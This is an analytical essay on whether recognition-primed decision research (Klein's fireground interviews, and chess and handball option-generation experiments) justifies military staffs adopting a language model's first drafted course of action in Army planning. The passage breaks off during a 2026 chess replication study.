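# Does recognition-primed decision theory justify adopting a language model's first course of action?

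## The argument from expert intuition to machine-written plans

The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model is the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced people recognize a situation as typical and act on the first workable option that comes to mind. Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s from interviews with firefighters, and critics of armies' slow, formal planning have drawn on it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now turn a written description of a mission into a plan within minutes, and a headquarters that receives one has to decide whether to work from it, ask for others or write its own. If good commanders take the first workable option they think of, it may seem that they can also take the first one a machine gives them, but whether that follows depends on why the commanders' habit works.

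### Commanders, staffs and the seven steps

A commander has authority over a military unit and is responsible for what it does. In a battalion or larger unit, the commander has a staff: an intelligence officer who studies the enemy, an operations officer who leads the planning, an executive officer who keeps the work moving, and specialists in supply, artillery and other fields. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, the US Army office that collects observations from exercises and deployments, says staff members seek out information in their own fields and assess how it affects the plans under development. Kuczynski (2023), introducing the office's handbook *Military Decision-Making Process*, says the commander has a vision and the staff turns it into something units can carry out.

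A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan that outlines how a unit will carry out its mission. For an attack on a defended town, one COA might hold the defenders in place from the front while the main force crosses a river to the north. Another might send the main force straight into the town, supported by heavy artillery fire. To become an order, either plan would need timings, routes, fuel arrangements and a task for every subordinate unit.

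The US Army's standard way of getting from a mission to an order is the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP). It grew out of a method for estimating a situation that goes back to the Prussian army of Frederick the Great, according to Hammel (2004), in *The 7-Step Model*, a monograph from the Army's school for advanced planners. The steps are:

1. Receipt of mission: an order arrives from the higher headquarters, and the commander gives the staff initial guidance.
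2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the order requires, what the enemy may do and what the ground allows.
3. COA development: the staff drafts several courses of action.
4. COA analysis: the staff wargames them, stepping each plan through the enemy's expected actions to test it.
5. COA comparison: the staff weighs the surviving plans against common criteria.
6. COA approval: the commander chooses.
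7. Orders production: the staff writes the chosen plan out as an order.

The number of courses of action a staff should draft is not firmly fixed. From the Green Notebook's *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018), an account by a former observer and coach of units in training, gives no set number and calls only for enough to offer the commander a choice. Three is customary, and Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, defends that custom from his experience of teaching the process. He writes that each course of action must differ in substance from the others and be able to succeed by itself. One becomes the plan. The others become branch plans, ready if circumstances change, or deception plans, which an enemy will find believable because they could have worked.

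Brender also gives an example of how to compare COAs. Suppose enemy air defences threaten the mission. One COA suppresses them with artillery, and another distracts them with a deception. If the staff expects sixty minutes without enemy fire from the first and thirty from the second, suppression scores better on that criterion. The staff then repeats the comparison for the other main risks, giving more weight to those that threaten the mission itself. Brender proposes this method without reporting a trial of it, but his example illustrates the case for developing several COAs, because a plan's weakness on some point is easier to see beside a plan that is strong there.

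Practice is often less orderly. Brender complains of staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)", meaning one plan the commander already wanted and two that nobody intends to use. The former observer at From the Green Notebook saw operations officers skip ahead to COA development without considering what the enemy might do. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on preventable problems in the process, makes the same complaint about jumping to COA development and contrasts this with the Army manual's proposal that mission analysis take 30 percent of the available time and COA development 20 percent. If Brender is right about the throwaways, a language model that offers a single plan would often be used by staffs that had already stopped seriously comparing plans, but this would not settle whether that habit is a good one.

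### What the Army allows when time is short

The Army does not expect a full MDMP every time. Hammel, working from the planning manuals in use when she wrote, noted that a staff could abbreviate the steps but should master the full procedure first. The Army's planning manual is Field Manual (FM) 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), though a figure credit in *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an article on artificial intelligence and the MDMP, points to a 2024 edition.

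The most direct shortcut is the directed course of action (COA), in which the commander names one COA and the staff develops and tests only that one. From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) describes this as a common way to save time, but warns that detailed plans based on one friendly COA and one enemy COA often lack flexibility. It suggests testing the single plan against several possible enemy actions overlaid in space and time.

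A second short form, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process, applies once an operation is under way and the plan no longer fits events. According to The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, the commander and staff need only a timely and effective solution and do not compare alternatives. The commander describes a new course of action, and a cell of the staff checks whether it is feasible, suitable and acceptable, then refines it if it passes.

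So American staffs already use single-option planning, the practice of developing and testing one course of action and replacing it only if it fails. In both short forms, though, the commander supplies the option and the staff checks it. With a machine draft, meaning a course of action written by a language model, the option comes from outside, and the commander and staff are both left to check it.

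### How a language model produces a draft

The user gives the model a text describing the mission, the friendly units, reports on the enemy, and the ground, usually with instructions about format. Unless someone has connected the model to maps or databases, this text is its only information about the particular battle. The model computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the draft is complete.

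Chance therefore affects the early words of a plan, and the rest of the draft follows from them. Suppose that after "the main effort attacks from the" the model gives "north" a probability of 0.6 and "east" 0.3. About six in ten drafts will then have the main effort attack from the north and three in ten from the east, and the rest of each plan, including the crossing sites, artillery positions and reserve, will fit that direction. Three US Army researchers, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warn that a user will not always get the same answer to the same question, and that this makes such systems harder to test and rely on. Detailed prompts reduce this variation. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word reduces it further, but the most likely plan may not be the best one.

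When a person thinks of several options in turn, the order may carry information, because the first option to come to mind may be the one that experience ties most closely to the situation. Ten separate requests to a model with the same prompt and settings are ten draws from one distribution, so their order gives no reason to prefer the first draft to the tenth.

Many newer systems are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. The technique began as a prompting method in which users asked the model to break a problem into parts, and the Modern War Institute article reports that it reduced some errors like those people make when they answer too fast. A reasoning model may draft and discard several plans in its intermediate text, so the single plan a staff receives may already have been chosen over others in a comparison the staff did not make.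 But more reasoning does not correct a false premise. The researchers give the example that if all birds fly and penguins are birds, then penguins fly, which is valid logic but false. In the same way, a plan can be well argued and still send a battalion over a bridge the enemy has destroyed.

The staff also cannot rely on the model's explanation of its own recommendation. According to the same article, an officer at an Army workshop on AI-generated courses of action worried about recommending one to his commander without being able to say why it was recommended. The model will give a reason if asked, but the researchers wrote that nobody yet knew whether such explanations were reliable or invented. They wrote when reasoning models were new, so their examples of error are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The officer's problem depends less on how recent the model is, because a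 planner can explain a plan he built himself in a way that he cannot explain one he was handed.

### The argument in premises

Klein found that experienced fire commanders seldom compared options side by side. Instead, they recognized a situation as a familiar type, which brought an action to mind. They then imagined how the action would play out, which Klein calls mental simulation, and went ahead unless they found a flaw they could not fix.

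From there to the machine draft, the argument runs:

1. Experienced commanders usually take the first workable option and do not compare it with others.
2. They decide well when they do so.
3. Comparing several courses of action is therefore unnecessary for a good decision.
4. A language model supplies a workable course of action at once.
5. A commander may therefore adopt the model's course of action without asking for others.

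This argument is a reconstruction that joins claims different authors have published separately. The claim about people appears in *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from ShadowBox Training, a company that trains people in this kind of decision making. It says of expert chess players: "If the first move you consider is good enough, why consider any other?" *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación* comes close to the claim about machines. It says that the seven planning steps often take more time than a staff has, and that AI available in the near term can ease this problem. But the primer doesn't discuss machine-written plans, and it goes on to say that recognition depends on years of experience. The AI article says that lack of time keeps staffs from exploring the full range of friendly and enemy actions, so it treats speed as a reason to consider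 more possibilities.

That second difference weakens the argument. Taking the first workable option is appealing partly because a commander at a fire has no time to find and weigh others. If a model writes a COA in a minute, a second and a third take little extra time. Wargaming each one still takes substantial effort, and a staff might reasonably stop at one draft for that reason. Saving effort on analysis is a different justification from Klein's, though, and needs its own evidence.

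The word "workable" also changes meaning over the course of the argument. Klein's commanders mentally tested an option before acting on it, so a workable option was one that had passed that test. Nobody has checked the model's output, so calling it "workable" expresses only a hope that it will work. The second premise also gives less support to the third than it appears to. It shows that certain people can do well without comparing options when the options are ones that occur to them. Someone whose options come from elsewhere may still need to compare them.

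### Three readings of the finding

How far the argument can be repaired depends on why the commanders' first options were good enough to act on. There are three possible explanations, and each requires different evidence.

On the procedure reading, single-option planning works no matter who wrote the option, because settling early on one plan frees time to test and detail it, and that time is worth more than a set of alternatives. For this to apply to machine-written plans, staffs that develop one option would have to plan about as well as staffs that compare several, even when the option was not the commander's own. Machine drafts would also have to be good enough, often enough, that staffs could fix or reject the bad ones through testing before time ran out. Even on this reading, which is the most favourable to the argument, a commander would not be justified in adopting an untested draft,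 because testing is part of the procedure that makes single-option planning work.

On the authorship reading, single-option planning works because the option comes from the decision maker's own experience. The ShadowBox Training primer comes close to this view: it treats recognition and mental simulation as rules of thumb that each need experience to work well, and predicts that they will fail in people who have none. The authorship reading is right only if first options are good in proportion to the experience behind them, and if commanders rely on that same experience to foresee how the plan will unfold. If both are true, Klein's finding does not support adopting a machine's draft. The draft might still be excellent, but evidence of that would have to come from tests of the model.

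Hammel's conclusions are broadly similar, though she wrote long before language models and asked only whether the Army should keep its seven steps. She recommended that the Army teach a recognition-based planning method alongside them, with the choice between the two depending on experience and familiarity with the situation. Her evidence came from doctrine, training-centre reports and a historical case, and included no experiment. She also observed that the Army promotes officers into positions that are new to them. Rank is therefore not proof of expertise, because a brigade commander may have twenty years of service but no experience of the operation at hand.

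On the recognition reading, an experienced commander can recognize a sound plan that someone else wrote. This is a familiar idea, since commanders routinely approve plans they did not draft. It depends on two conditions. First, expertise in going from a situation to an action must also work in reverse, so that a commander who reads a finished plan notices what is wrong with it. Second, reading the plan must not change the commander's own view of the situation, because a fluent draft that defines the problem before the commander has looked at it would weaken the judgment needed to check the plan. If both conditions hold, an experienced commander could adopt a machine draft after testing it, but a junior staff officer could not claim the same justification for doing so.

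These readings can each be partly right. The quality of a first option might depend on the experience of whoever produced it, while the ability to reject a bad option depends only on the reader's experience. A commander would then have no reason to presume that a machine's draft is good, but some reason to trust his own judgment of it. A staff that accepted the simple form of the argument would mistakenly presume the draft is sound and use the theory as a reason to examine it less closely.

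## How experienced commanders described their decisions: the field interviews

The claim that good commanders take the first workable option began with interviews that Klein's company held with fire officers in 1985. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, reported the results to the US Army Research Institute, which wanted such research to help design decision aids for headquarters staffs. The researchers had guessed that an officer at a fire, with no time to weigh many options, would compare just two. They thought this a radical idea, but in most of the decisions they examined, the officer reported thinking of only one option.

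### What the interviewers did

The researchers asked ten fire departments to take part, and seven agreed. They interviewed 26 officers, most of them chiefs, with 12 to 37 years of service and an average of 23. Each officer described at least one incident that had been unusual or hard to command. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

Interviews lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then laid the events out on a timeline and went back over them, asking what he had known at each point, what he was trying to achieve, what else he had considered, and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. Finally, they divided each story into decision points, the moments when the officer could have done something else. They identified 156 decision points, about five per incident.

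The officers rarely saw these moments as decisions. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. They counted a moment as a decision point if at least two options existed, even hypothetically. This rule excluded moments when only one action was possible, but it also made the total of 156 depend partly on the researchers' choices. If they had divided the stories into smaller steps, they would probably have counted more small, obvious choices and found a higher share of decisions made without comparing options.

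| How the officer settled on an action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar pattern | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Deliberated between options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Selected from options received from an external source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

In a pattern match, the officer saw the fire as a familiar type and knew from that what to do. These matches made up 81 percent of the total. Only three of the 127 drew on the memory of a single incident. In one, an officer noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen into the street, and moved the crowd back.

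Officers who deliberated usually settled the matter on a single consideration such as safety or time. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a ladder over climbing what was left of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Officers who constructed an option had met something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. (The discussion in the same study counts 16 comparisons where the table has 18, a slip too small to matter.)

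These figures describe how the officers decided but don't measure how well. Klein and colleagues wrote that they were concerned with the process and "not the correctness of the decisions", and they found errors of judgment in some incidents. The study therefore doesn't establish the second premise of the argument from expert intuition, that commanders decide well when they take the first workable option. The only sign it gives of the officers' quality is their long service. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, which describes the interview technique that grew out of this work, Klein and MacGregor (1988) warned that organisations tend to identify expertise with rank or years served, and that neither tracks performance as closely as one would like.

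### Options that came from someone else

The row of zeros in the table, for choices among supplied options, matters most for a machine draft. The researchers included this category because in laboratory studies of decision making the experimenter usually supplies the options and the subject picks one. They found no fire officer doing this. In all 127 pattern matches, therefore, the action came from the officer's own experience, and the finding that one option was usually enough concerns options that arose this way. The zeros don't show that supplied options turn out badly, because there were no such cases to observe. A single plan handed to a commander would also have fitted awkwardly into this category, which covers choices among several options.

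In a few of the detailed accounts, someone else proposed the action. A senior officer relieved one commander and gave him an order he believed to be wrong, and he had to think about whether to obey. The researchers listed this among the deliberated decisions. At a car crash, firefighters shouted for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool for freeing a trapped driver. The rescue commander had noticed that the roof supports were already severed. He imagined pushing the roof aside and lifting the driver out, went through the movements in his mind at least twice, and then had his crew do it. Both commanders judged the proposal against their own view of the situation, which is what the recognition reading requires of a commander who reads a machine draft. Two anecdotes are weak support, though, and in both cases the proposal came from trained firefighters at the same incident.

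Officers also relied on each other's reports, more readily when they knew each other. Commanders generally accepted what their captains and lieutenants told them without checking. But at a factory fire, a captain who had not worked with the commander before radioed that the roof was becoming dangerous and felt that nobody was taking him seriously. He had to climb down and repeat the warning face to face.

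The researchers who proposed the RPD model hypothesized that decision aids offering options would go unused under time pressure or would make performance worse, while aids that helped a commander understand the situation would improve it. They had tested neither hypothesis, but the first conflicts with citing the model in support of machine-written courses of action.

### The fire nobody recognized

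One incident differed so much from the rest that the researchers reported its figures separately. On Christmas Eve, in a wind chill of minus 40 degrees Fahrenheit, a tank ruptured at an oil pumping station, and the oil caught fire and burned for a week. Fire companies came from six small towns, and nobody was clearly in charge. The site had no water supply and very little foam. None of the officers had seen anything like it, and one recalled that "our heads were like stone."

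According to the text of the study, the officers reached roughly 59 percent of their decisions at this fire by conscious deliberation, but the table lists only 8 deliberated decisions out of 22, or 36 percent. Adding the four constructed options raises the share to 55 percent. On any of these figures, the officers deliberated more often at this fire than at the other incidents, where they deliberated over 10 of 134 decisions, about 7 percent.

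We cannot tell from one unusual fire whether the chiefs compared options because they lacked experience, though Klein and colleagues do describe them as reduced to the level of novices. Other conditions changed too. Nine of the 22 decisions took longer than five minutes, while none of the other 134 did. The officers also reached their deliberated decisions almost entirely in group conferences, and the researchers allowed that the deliberation might belong to the group more than to any one person's thinking. The same problem applies to a military staff, because a headquarters that spends a day conferring over a kind of attack its members have never planned has more in common with the pumping station than with a house fire.

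The chiefs had considered sending men up a ladder on the side of a burning tank to spread foam around its rim, but judged it too dangerous. Consultants from an oil company then arrived and insisted on doing it. Their truck needed fuel, their equipment froze, and they gave up. Specialists from a second company came later and put the fire out. The chiefs said it was clear at once that these men knew what to do, and one captain said that they too climbed the tank. Since the same broad option failed with one team and succeeded with the other, its worth seems to have depended largely on the experience of the people carrying it out. The chiefs appear to have judged both teams correctly, but they told the story after they knew how each attempt had ended. They described the team that failed as arrogant and the team that succeeded as appreciative of local efforts, and we can't know how much of that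 they thought at the time.

### From the interviews to a model

The researchers built the RPD model from these accounts, and Klein set out a fuller version in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). In that version, a decision maker who recognizes a situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues deserve attention, what to expect next, and what action is typical.

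The model comes in three forms. In a simple match, the decision maker recognizes the situation and carries out the obvious action. The middle form, which Klein calls developing a course of action, adds mental simulation. The decision maker imagines carrying out the typical action and changes it if he foresees a problem. If he can't fix it, he drops it and considers the next most typical action. In the complex form, the situation is unclear or has stopped making sense, so the decision maker looks for more information and reassesses what is going on before deciding what to do.

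A fire in an apartment building illustrates how these fit together. The commander arrived to find no smoke at the front, went around to the side, and saw flames in the laundry chute. He judged that the fire was just starting up a vertical shaft. The response to such a fire is to get above it, so he sent crews with hoses to the first and second floors, expecting them to be in time. They reported that the fire had already passed them, and when he walked back to the front he saw smoke coming from under the roof. He now pictured the fire reaching the top floor and spreading along the hall, so he changed his goal and his actions. He stopped trying to put the fire out, called for a second alarm, and ordered his crews to search for the occupants.

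In the best-known case from the 1985 interviews, the commander reacted to a failed expectation before he could explain it. A captain led a crew into a house, found flames shooting up in a room beyond the living room, and had his men spray them with water. The heat did not drop. He usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel how hot the room was and also noticed how quiet it was. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, which is why the water had done nothing and why the room was so hot but so quiet.

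The captain attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues inferred that he was reacting to a mismatch between an ordinary house fire and this one's combination of heat, quiet and resistance to water. Their explanation is plausible, but the captain did not give it himself, and he was recalling an event from ten years earlier. The study's two accounts of the event also differ. In the main text, the floor falls within a minute of the crew leaving, while in the longer account the captain is still inside, looking for a man he wrongly believed missing, and escapes through a window.

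If the explanation is right, a commander who borrows a plan might lack the protection the captain had. The captain noticed that something was wrong because he had his own expectation of how the fire should behave. A commander who takes over a machine-written draft has such expectations only if he works them out himself or the staff writes them into the plan. The interviews don't show whether he would notice as quickly when an expectation written by somebody else failed.

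Officers also relied on cues such as the colour of smoke, the brightness of flames, which indicated the fire's temperature, and the springiness of a roof underfoot. The researchers said nobody could describe that springiness to a person who had not felt it. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, which used the same interview technique with thirty experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria, sorted 41 cues into five types, including signs of danger and signs of the nature of the problem. Klein and colleagues also looked for rules that a novice could safely follow and found none. For example, the rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" is correct, but a novice who cannot tell when a roof is about to collapse cannot use it.

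### How much testing the commanders did

Mental simulation has become the best-known part of the model, partly because the stories that illustrate it are vivid. In one, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters held her by the arms and legs. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness. He imagined fastening it, saw that turning her to do so would endanger everyone, and judged that fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a second kind of strap because it had the same weakness. Then he thought of the belt firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It buckles easily from behind, so he sent for it. All this took less than a minute.

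The rescue nearly failed because ladder belts are made to fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have worked better, but he had not thought of it at the time. He had found the faults in two other options by mental simulation, but missed the fault in the one he chose. Simulating those options also could not supply one he had not thought of. A staff that wargames a single machine draft faces the same limit, since wargaming tests that plan and will not necessarily suggest a better one.

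In most decisions at the fires, Klein and colleagues wrote, events triggered immediate recognition of what to do, and the officer did it. The officers reported no conscious examination of the option. By their own estimates, they made 114 of the 127 pattern matches in under a minute. The researchers had no separate category for options that an officer imagined carrying out before acting, so the table does not show how common this mental simulation was.

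In many of these cases, commanders reported no test of their first option before using it. Unless the fires were easy enough that a worse option would also have worked, the option was good enough because of the recognition that produced it. This favours the authorship reading of Klein's finding over the procedure reading. If commanders had always tested their first option, one could argue that testing makes single-option planning safe, and that the same test would work for an option from any source, including a language model.

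Mental simulation can also go wrong when the decision maker uses it to work out what is happening. Klein's chapter discusses an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about a Libyan aircraft that had strayed into Israeli-controlled airspace. The plane seemed about to land, then turned away to the west. The general tried and failed to imagine why an innocent pilot would do that, so he concluded that the flight was not innocent and had it forced down. It was a passenger airliner, and most of the people on board died. Klein argues that even in hindsight it is hard to specify a better way of deciding. That may be true, but the general treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there was none, which is reliable only if he would probably have thought of one had it existed.

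### Other groups, other proportions

The figure of 80 percent is the highest that Klein and his colleagues found. Their 1993 book compares it with the results of later studies:

| Group studied | Decision points | Decided by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders (the 1985 interviews) | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
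| Forest fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Klein attributes the drop from 80 to 58 percent among experienced fire commanders to the 1985 study counting every decision point, including trivial ones, while the second study counted only unusual ones. On hard decisions, then, experienced officers relied on recognition somewhat more than half the time. The coding rule tended to lower that share, because any sign that an officer had contrasted two options, even briefly, put the decision in the analytical group. Still, "usually consider one option" describes a commander's decisions overall better than his hardest ones, and choosing a brigade's plan of attack is more like the hardest ones.

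The gap between experts and novices, 58 against 46 percent, is in the direction the authorship reading would predict, but it is small. With 48 decisions in one group and 33 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about eleven percentage points, almost as large as the difference. It would probably be larger if the calculation didn't treat decisions by the same officer as independent. The design engineers were under no time pressure and still relied on recognition for 60 percent of difficult decisions, so haste cannot be the only reason people stop at one option.

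The forest fire study is the closest of these to the work of a military staff. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, examined how expert commanders shared out decisions while fighting forest fires. Recognition accounted for 56 percent of decisions about fighting the fire but 39 percent of organisational decisions, such as whether to relieve someone of command. In one discussion, a staff member pointed out that a slight shift in the wind would bring the fire across the road the team was using to move crews to and from the fire line. The others saw the danger and moved the traffic to a less convenient road, without scoring the two roads against each other. This is single-option planning by a group, and it is some evidence that experienced people can spot a weakness in a plan that is not theirs alone, though everyone in the room knew the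 fire and had a part in the work.

### How far to trust what they remembered

All the figures from the 1985 study depend on the officers' memories. Most of the incidents had happened within the past year, but eleven of the 32 were more than three years old. The researchers inferred time pressure largely from the timeline because officers found it hard to judge. Coding an incident took three to seven hours, so the researchers did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. Instead, a colleague read and criticized each analysis. For the later studies, Klein cites 87 to 94 percent agreement between coders, which is evidence that the classification was consistent but not that the officers remembered correctly.

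A deeper objection is that people often cannot report accurately on their own mental processes, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. Klein and colleagues answered that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, rather than simply why they acted. They had also looked for deliberation first and accepted another description only when they could not find it, and the officers had insisted that they were not choosing between options. This answers the suspicion that the officers were telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear, but the officers may still have compared options too quickly or too far below awareness to remember doing so. Klein replied in 1993 that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims such hidden comparisons exist, which is reasonable if the aim is only to describe decisions. But if they do exist,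 the commander's first idea has already been chosen over others using his own experience.

Klein and colleagues said they had conducted the 1985 interviews to generate hypotheses and were not offering the interviews as firm evidence for the model.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on memory. Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes, in *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, recorded what professional firefighters said while playing the commander in simulated fires. This removes the delay between deciding and reporting, but the simulation also removes the danger of a real fire. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, fitted 23 British incident commanders with head-mounted cameras and filmed them at 33 real emergencies. Within a day, each commander watched their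 own footage and explained the decisions in it. Two researchers, both serving fire officers, coded the film into periods of assessing the situation, forming a plan and carrying one out, and then calculated how often each activity led to each of the others.

British guidance at the time taught commanders to assess, plan and then act. On film they mostly went straight from assessing to acting, whatever the level of risk or time pressure. This is good independent evidence that commanders under pressure seldom weigh alternatives, and it does not rest on unaided recall. But Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also found little sign that the commanders thought ahead to the consequences of their actions, which fits poorly with a model in which they regularly imagine an action through before taking it. A camera can miss a few seconds of silent thought, and the commanders' explanations may not have recovered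 it all. Still, the 1985 interviews point the same way, so experienced commanders seem to use mental simulation when an option worries them rather than routinely checking every option.

### From the fireground to the headquarters

Arthur Athens, a US Marine Corps major, pointed out that most of this research concerns people who were not soldiers. To help fill the gap, he compared the RPD model with the memoirs of two generals, the British field marshal William Slim and the Israeli major general Avraham Adan, in *Unravelling the Mystery of Battlefield Coup D'oeil* (1992). (*Coup d'oeil* is a military term for taking in a situation at a glance.) He concluded that the model captured much of how they decided, and that commanders also bring predispositions to battle that narrow their choices in advance. Memoirs are weaker evidence than interviews, because the generals wrote them for the public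 and nobody could ask the generals about options they left out. The only soldiers in the 1993 comparison are the tank platoon leaders, who were cadets in their first ten days of training.

The conditions in which Klein found recognition most common also only partly match those of a headquarters. People relied on it more when they were experienced, pressed for time and dealing with unstable situations. They turned to analysis when their information came as text and numbers, when different groups disagreed, when a problem had many interacting parts, and when they would have to justify their choice. Much of a planning staff's work fits this second set of conditions. Klein still thought that too much analysis could spoil the drafting of an order, where speed counts. But he made an exception for predicting what the enemy will do. He wrote that planners need to find the worst thing the enemy might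 do, and that relying on recognition can lead to tunnel vision and self-deception.

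## Is the first option the best one? Experiments in chess and sport

Klein's interviews with fire officers recorded how they made decisions, but nobody graded those decisions. In chess and ball games, researchers can grade decisions. In an option-generation experiment, a player looks at a chess position or a scene from a match and immediately says what he would do. He then lists any other options he can think of, and finally names the one he would choose. Independent judges rate each option, so researchers can check whether the first one was good, whether it was better than the later ones, and whether the player did well to keep it.

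Klein has written that experienced people "usually identify an effective option as the first one they consider" (quoted in Vidulich and Tsang, 2026, *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*). That means the first option is usually good enough. A stronger claim is that the first option is usually better than whatever would have come next. A commander who only needs something that works can rely on the weaker claim, but anyone who says that looking for alternatives is wasted effort needs the stronger one.

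### Take-the-first

Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, tested the idea on chess players. Skilled players tended to produce their options in order of quality, strongest first. The researchers did not vary the time available or separate sharp tactical positions from slower strategic ones. Chess programs in 1995 also could not grade moves as reliably as today's can.

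Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed a rule that would explain this pattern and tested it on handball players. Take-the-first means choosing the first option that comes to mind. It applies when players must come up with their own options and several may be reasonable. Under this rule, options come to mind roughly in order of how well they fit the situation, and the player stops after a few and picks the first. The handball players stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60 percent of the time. Players whose search strategy produced fewer options made better decisions, and their final choices matched their first ones more often.

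Stopping at the first option suits someone whose better options tend to come to mind first but who is poor at judging them afterwards. Suppose a player's first idea is sound 70 percent of the time, his second 50 percent and his third 30 percent. If he thinks of all three but can't tell them apart and picks at random, his chance of a sound plan falls from 70 percent to 50 percent. But if he can reliably tell a sound option from an unsound one, he fails only when all three are unsound. That happens about 10 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105), as long as the soundness of each option is independent of the others.

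This is a problem for the recognition reading. A commander who can tell a sound plan from an unsound one would benefit from seeing several machine drafts, if he had time to read them and they didn't all share the same fault. His skill is a reason to trust his judgment of a draft, but not to stop at the first one.

Later work in sport mostly found that the rule works better for better players. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, followed handball players of several skill levels for two years and tracked their eye movements. Raab has since cited the results as evidence that taking the first option requires a high level of expertise. In another handball experiment, *When to blink and when to think*, 54 players chose what to do in attacking situations, and those who preferred to decide intuitively chose faster and better. However,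 the experts were also the most intuitive group, so preferring intuition may partly have been a sign of skill.

The laboratory studies in *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) compared intuition with analysis in two tasks, one about basketball and one about telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the field well. The handbag task is closer than most to that of a commander reading a language model's draft, because the expert is judging something someone else made.

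Belling, Suss and Ward (2015), in *The effect of time constraint on anticipation, decision making, and option generation*, asked soccer players what they would do next, with and without a time limit. The players' options fitted take-the-first only when there was no time limit, which the researchers had not expected. This is a problem for take-the-first, which people usually defend as a way to cope with haste.

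### Thirty-four strong chess players

Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, ran the most detailed test of whether skill changes the order in which options come to mind. Most of their 34 players were competitors at a European university championship in Budapest. The researchers grouped them by Elo rating, which chess organisations calculate from a player's results. Beginners fall below 1000 and grandmasters are usually above 2500. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

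Each player saw four positions, two tactical and two strategic. He had 15 seconds to write down the best move, then 45 seconds to add other candidates, then four minutes to calculate and keep or change his first move. Two grandmasters, consulting a strong chess program, agreed on a score for each move. Five points meant the best move, four a good move with a definite aim, three a move that held the balance, two an inaccuracy that might cause problems, and one a blunder that lost the game.

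| Group | Players | Mean Elo rating | Mean move quality (1 to 5) | Mean number of moves listed | Was the first move better than later ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 10 | 2,506 | 3.75 | 3.58 | Yes |
| Experts | 14 | 2,227 | 3.26 | 3.04 | No clear difference |
| Advanced players | 10 | 1,659 | 2.60 | 2.75 | No clear difference |

Only the masters' first moves were significantly better than their second and third. The middle group were very good players by ordinary standards, and by the rating formula, they would score about one point in every six games against the masters. Yet the researchers found no such difference among their moves. Many players in the two lower groups listed no third move, and Medvegy and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data may have hidden an effect.

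Masters also played about as well in 15 seconds as after four more minutes, while the other two groups improved with time. This is the result that most favours trusting an expert's first idea, but it is fragile because the test of whether extra time helped the groups differently fell short of significance (p = .07), and the master group was ten people looking at four positions.

The researchers had also predicted that masters would list fewer moves, since a person with a good first idea has less need for alternatives. The masters listed more, but the difference was not significant.

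### The replication with weaker players

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment to find the level of skill at which the first option becomes reliable. Raab helped devise take-the-first and co-wrote the 2022 study, so the negative results don't come from opponents of the heuristic.

They recruited 92 players, aged 9 to 72, through the German Chess Association's mailing list, aiming for an average Elo rating below 2000. The players took an online survey with the same four positions and time limits, and were told not to get help from people or programs.

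Players kept their first move as their final choice in 37.3 percent of cases. First, second, third and fourth moves did not differ significantly in quality (F(3, 992) = 1.73, p = .159). If a move's quality did not depend on its place in the order, differences at least this large, relative to the spread of scores within each place, would still occur about one time in six.

First moves did have the highest average, so they may have a small advantage that the test couldn't confirm. Pooling the players' results could also hide an advantage. Stronger players wrote down more moves, so they probably contributed a larger share of the fourth moves. That would raise the average for later moves even if each player's own moves got worse down the list.

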